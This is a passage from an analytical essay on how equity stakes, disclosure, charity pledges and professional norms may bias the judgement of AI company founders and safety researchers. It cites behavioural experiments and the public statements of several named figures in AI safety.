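The average Anthropic co-founder held about $20 billion of shares at the offer price, before any donations. Nobody can run an experiment with stakes that large. When Weisel and Shalvi repeated their study in Britain, doubling the prizes did not change how much people cheated, whereas the pooled experiments suggest that larger rewards increase cheating. Neither result is a good guide to the effect of a stake two billion times the driver's $10.

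A fortune could make the bias worse, because a founder has more to lose by admitting a mistake. It could also make founders more careful, since they have years to think, critics watching, and perhaps their own lives at risk if they are wrong. The laboratory results are therefore better evidence that a stake can distort sincere judgement than of how much it distorts a billionaire's.

A 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that drug and device studies paid for by the manufacturer reported favourable results 27% more often than other studies, and favourable conclusions 34% more often. The usual checks on quality, such as whether researchers assigned patients at random, did not explain the difference.

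Companies can get such results without anyone falsifying data. They can compare a new drug with a weak dose of an old one, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. They may also pay mostly for trials of drugs that are likely to work, which would not be bias. The review compared studies that different people had chosen to fund, so it cannot separate these causes.

The comparison with AI is nevertheless fairly close, because AI companies also choose which tests to run on their own models and which results to publish. A safety team could run every test honestly and still make a model look safer than it is if the company chose the tests. Removing one researcher's shares would not fix this. Medicine's main remedy has been to make researchers register their plans before a trial starts, so that outsiders can see what they later left out.

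### Disclosure

The simplest safeguard is to disclose the conflict of interest. When Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, its announcement disclosed close ties between the two organisations. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Holden Karnofsky, who ran it. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. He joined OpenAI's board as part of the deal, and OpenAI later made both Amodeis vice-presidents.

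The announcement disclosed these ties, so outsiders could take them into account, but it left the decision with the same people. Open Philanthropy could have asked someone without friends at OpenAI to make the recommendation, much as Christiano now stays out of the government's evaluations of AI models. Later that year, it decided to generally stop publishing disclosures about relationships.

Disclosing a financial interest can even make people's judgements worse. In 2005 Daylian Cain, Loewenstein and Don Moore asked students to guess the value of the coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Other students examined the jar closely and advised them. Advisers who earned more when the guess was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when the guess was high suggested about $20, or about $24 if they had to disclose this incentive. The guessers discounted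 the advice when they were told of the incentive, but not by enough, so their guesses were less accurate than without the disclosure.

The advisers may have felt entitled to exaggerate once people had been warned, or they may have exaggerated because they expected people to discount their advice. But they were strangers with no reputation to protect, and they could not avoid the conflict. In later experiments by Sunita Sah and Loewenstein, advisers who could turn down a conflict of interest often did so when they would otherwise have had to disclose it. This suggests that disclosure works best when people can still refuse the money.

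Karnofsky has since disclosed a good deal. In 2023, when he was moving from grantmaking to work on AI safety standards, a reader asked about his wife's shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. He said she had pledged 80% of her Anthropic equity to charity, though the pledge was not legally binding, and none of her OpenAI equity. He often opened meetings by mentioning this conflict of interest, and said he might take a purely advisory role or even decide he could not work in the area.

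The following year Karnofsky took a job at a policy think tank, and another reader guessed that he might be among the ten people who would lose the most money if governments paused AI. Karnofsky replied that his wife had no immediate plan to sell or give away all her shares. He said that the decision was hers, that the shares carried important voting rights, and that he could not claim to be impartial anyway while married to the company's president. He also said he would pause AI development worldwide if it were up to him, and that nearly everything he argued for would reduce the value of the shares if it had any effect.

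The point about marriage is right, and few people in his position admit it so plainly. The point about votes has weakened since the listing, because the co-founders' control no longer depends much on their ordinary shares. Readers could compare his claim that he argued against his own financial interest with what he did next. In 2026 he led the revision that dropped Anthropic's promise to pause, which is unlikely to have hurt the share price. Even with his disclosure, readers had to decide for themselves how far to discount his reasons.

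### Refusing equity

A person can avoid a financial stake in a company by declining its shares. Joe Carlsmith faced this choice in November 2025, when he joined Anthropic to help write the document that describes how Claude should think and behave. He had spent years at Open Philanthropy studying how AI might destroy humanity. When he left, he wrote that the chance of this was at least 10% and that Anthropic itself might help cause it.

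A reader asked why he felt comfortable taking equity when his job might require him to say that a model was unsafe. The reader argued that evidence of danger would probably be ambiguous, and that even honourable people rationalise in such cases.

Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. A shareholder who decided in favour of safety could lose a lot of money, and refusing the shares "would indeed go far" towards solving the problem. But he wanted the money, partly to give away and partly for himself. It would give him security and the freedom to choose his next job, pay for his own projects, and help his family and any children he might have. He decided to accept the shares for now, reconsider as he learned more about his role, and give them up if he came to think the conflict outweighed the benefits.

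He also doubted that only safety staff should bear the burden. If every employee took cash instead of shares, the conflict would disappear for everyone. If only the safety team did, the company would have to raise their salaries to make up the difference. If safety staff gave up their shares without a raise, their jobs would pay much less than jobs making models more powerful, and some good researchers who cared about both safety and money would choose those jobs instead.

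This is a serious objection to asking for individual sacrifice, but it does not explain why Carlsmith himself should take the shares. He had named a fix, equal pay in cash, and could have asked for it. To his credit, he didn't pretend his reasons were purely charitable. The weakness of his plan is that he will have to judge whether the shares are biasing him while he owns them, and the students in the lawsuit experiments wrongly thought they could make that kind of judgement about themselves.

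He had two other protections. He had published detailed opinions on the dangers before he joined, so outsiders can compare them with whatever he says later. He also planned to live so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose their value. The dice experiments offer slight support for the second protection. When Weisel and Shalvi added £2 to every payment, so that players earned something even if they did not match, people cheated somewhat less, though the difference could have been due to chance.

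Other readers disagreed about how much the shares mattered. An Anthropic employee said that when he argued internally for things that would cost the company money, he hardly thought about his own shares. He worried more about his friends, his secure and prestigious job, and the pleasure of knowing things outsiders didn't. Someone replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them. The employee accepted that outsiders had no reason to take his word for it.

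His list fits the experiments well, since affiliation alone swayed people in the accounting study and the dice players on fixed pay still cheated for their partners. But another reader pointed out that if colleagues bias people more than shares do, the sensible response is to refuse the shares and also plan for the colleagues' influence.

One reader defended shareholding by arguing that an employee who urges caution is more persuasive inside the company if everyone knows caution will cost him money. This is plausible within Anthropic, but outsiders mostly can't tell which policies would raise the share price, so they find an adviser with no shares easier to trust. Shares also don't stop every holder from speaking out. Daniel Kokotajlo was ready to lose most of his family's wealth to remain free to criticise OpenAI.

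Dan Hendrycks went further than Carlsmith when he became safety adviser to Elon Musk's new company, xAI, in 2023. He told TIME that he held no equity and took a salary of $1 a year to avoid conflicts of interest. His newsletter had warned that the company would probably make AI developers compete harder and spend less effort on safety. He said the warning still applied, but that xAI would be among the leading companies anyway and he would rather advise it.

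Hendrycks's terms removed nearly all of his direct financial interest in xAI, so greed is a poor explanation of why he joined. But he still had the influence that comes with the post, and he might come to feel loyal to the people he advised. His reason for joining also had the same form as the one Anthropic's founders give, that the company will exist anyway. Few people can work for $1 a year. Hendrycks could because he also ran the Center for AI Safety, so his arrangement may suit outside advisers better than full-time staff.

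The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust own no shares in the company. This seems a reasonable minimum for people who can stop a release or dismiss an executive, because the public has to trust their decisions without seeing most of the evidence.

### Pledging shares away

Many people at Anthropic have kept their shares but promised to give much of the money to charity. A binding pledge removes the motive of spending the money on oneself, for the part it covers. The Anthropic employee who answered Carlsmith's readers had legally committed half of his equity and expected to donate most of the rest. The co-founders' promise of 80% is much larger but would be hard to enforce.

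Employees who plan to donate their shares still have a reason to want the company to do well, because they will have more to give. If an employee who tests new models holds $1.2 million of shares, recommending a delay that cuts the share price by 10% would lower their value by $120,000 and leave less to donate. Matching by the employer strengthens this incentive. Anthropic matches early employees' gifts three for one and later recruits' gifts one for one, though one employee, who had pledged half of his own equity, said that later recruits can give only up to a quarter of theirs.

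| What the employee has done | Own loss from a delay | Charities' loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took cash instead of shares | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Kept all the shares | $120,000 | $0 | $120,000 |
| Pledged a quarter, matched one for one | $90,000 | $60,000 | $150,000 |
| Pledged half, matched three for one | $60,000 | $240,000 | $300,000 |

The early employee who pledges half also halves her own loss from a delay. But if she cares about the charities as much as herself, the loss that matters to her is two and a half times what it was before she pledged. She might well find it easier to act on the charities' loss than on her own, because protecting money for sick children does not feel like greed. The Hungarian students seem to have found something similar when less than €1 was at stake.

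Donors at Anthropic may also have increased their exposure to the share price. The same employee believed that many colleagues had used money from earlier share sales to buy more shares through their stock options, because tax rules made this a good way to have more to donate later. Buying more makes sense for someone who expects the price to rise and wants to give as much as possible, but it also makes their future donations depend more on one company.

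A pledge to give away wealth can't remove a founder's wish to have been right. Even if he gave away every share, he would still have spent years telling recruits, governments and perhaps his own family that building AI was the careful choice. If he changed his mind, he would have to tell them that he had helped to endanger them, which could be harder to face than losing money.

In *What just happened?* Richard Ngo complains that people in the movement treat donations, and sacrifices such as giving up meat, as evidence that someone deserves power. He thinks Sam Bankman-Fried proved that altruism and integrity are different things. He sees much better evidence in a willingness to stand up to powerful people when few others will. A founder's pledge to donate is good evidence that he is not in it mainly for the money, but it is little evidence of whether he would report bad news about his own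 company.

Donors could break the link by selling their shares as soon as the rules allow and putting the proceeds into something unrelated to AI. They would give up any later rise in the price, which will be hard for people who expect AI to make their shares far more valuable. An employee who did this would also be more credible when she spoke about the company, since what she said could no longer affect how much she had to give to charity.

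### Ngo's three norms and a job offer

Disclosure, refusing equity and pledging all deal with a stake that someone already has or is about to get. Ngo proposes three norms for the decision itself. He starts by comparing arguments for small, clever interventions in AI with an investor's claim that the market is a bubble but he will sell before it bursts. Such investors can be right, but most fool themselves, and meanwhile their money makes the bubble bigger.

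His first norm is to choose as if on behalf of many people. He expects colleagues to copy each other's choices, and he argues that the norm builds trust in the field and that underestimating one's influence is worse than overestimating it. A person who followed the norm would be less likely to join a company she thought unethical in the hope of limiting its harm, or to race "because we're the good guys".

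Carlsmith doubts that this reasoning applies to whole companies, because if a careful company dropped out, its rivals would carry on regardless. The norm works better among people who think alike, such as safety researchers considering the same few employers.

The second norm is to say in advance what would change one's mind and, if that happens, to admit it publicly or announce that one's reasons have changed. Ngo thinks individuals should do this in their own names, because nobody feels responsible for a group statement. He argues that if Dario Amodei had publicly said he intended not to push AI capabilities forward, employees and outsiders could have responded when Anthropic began to do so. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* provides some laboratory support for formal promises, though an oath about a dice game is much simpler than a promise about one's career.

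Ngo's third norm is to have enough integrity to sometimes move away from money, prestige or power. Jan Kulveit thinks few people can keep this up. He says he knows perhaps tens of people who can let their fear of AI override their other wishes in a sensible way. He says others who try end up with one belief dominating all their others, which he thinks is unhealthy and bad for research. He would rather change what the field rewards. Ngo answered that he was mainly trying to influence a few leaders, whose example would make the norm easier for everyone else to follow.

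To see what the norms require, suppose a researcher earns $150,000 a year testing AI models at a nonprofit. A frontier company offers her $250,000 in cash and $1.2 million of shares that she would earn over four years, with none in the first year. She would run the tests used to decide whether a new model is safe to release. She thinks the company is more careful than its rivals, and that somebody worse might take the job if she refuses.

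She applies the first norm by asking what should happen if everyone like her got the same offer. If there are 40 experienced evaluators outside the companies and only she leaves, 39 remain, but if all 40 leave, the companies get excellent safety teams and nobody outside is left to check their work. A rule that nobody should ever accept would also be bad, because companies would fill these jobs with people who weren't worried. She might settle on a rule that evaluators should accept only if they can delay a release and can tell outsiders when the company overrules them, and she could ask for those terms before she signs.

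To follow the second norm, she publishes the conditions under which she would leave. She might resign if the company released a model that had failed her tests, or if it blocked her from publishing an unfavourable result for more than six months. She should also set a date for reviewing the decision, ideally in the eleventh month, because her first shares arrive in the twelfth. Those shares, worth $300,000, would give her a new reason to think that things were going fairly well.

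For the third, she asks for the whole package in cash, or turns down the shares and lives on $250,000, which is still $100,000 more than she earns now. If the company won't agree to her conditions, she stays at the nonprofit. This would cost her up to $1.6 million over four years, and hardly anyone would hear about it.

Even if she follows all three norms, she may come to like her colleagues and not want to let them down. If the company releases a model that narrowly failed one of her tests, she could decide that the test was badly designed and that her condition doesn't apply. She would be safer if she had already asked a former colleague at the nonprofit, who has no shares in the company and no friends there, to decide whether the condition applies.
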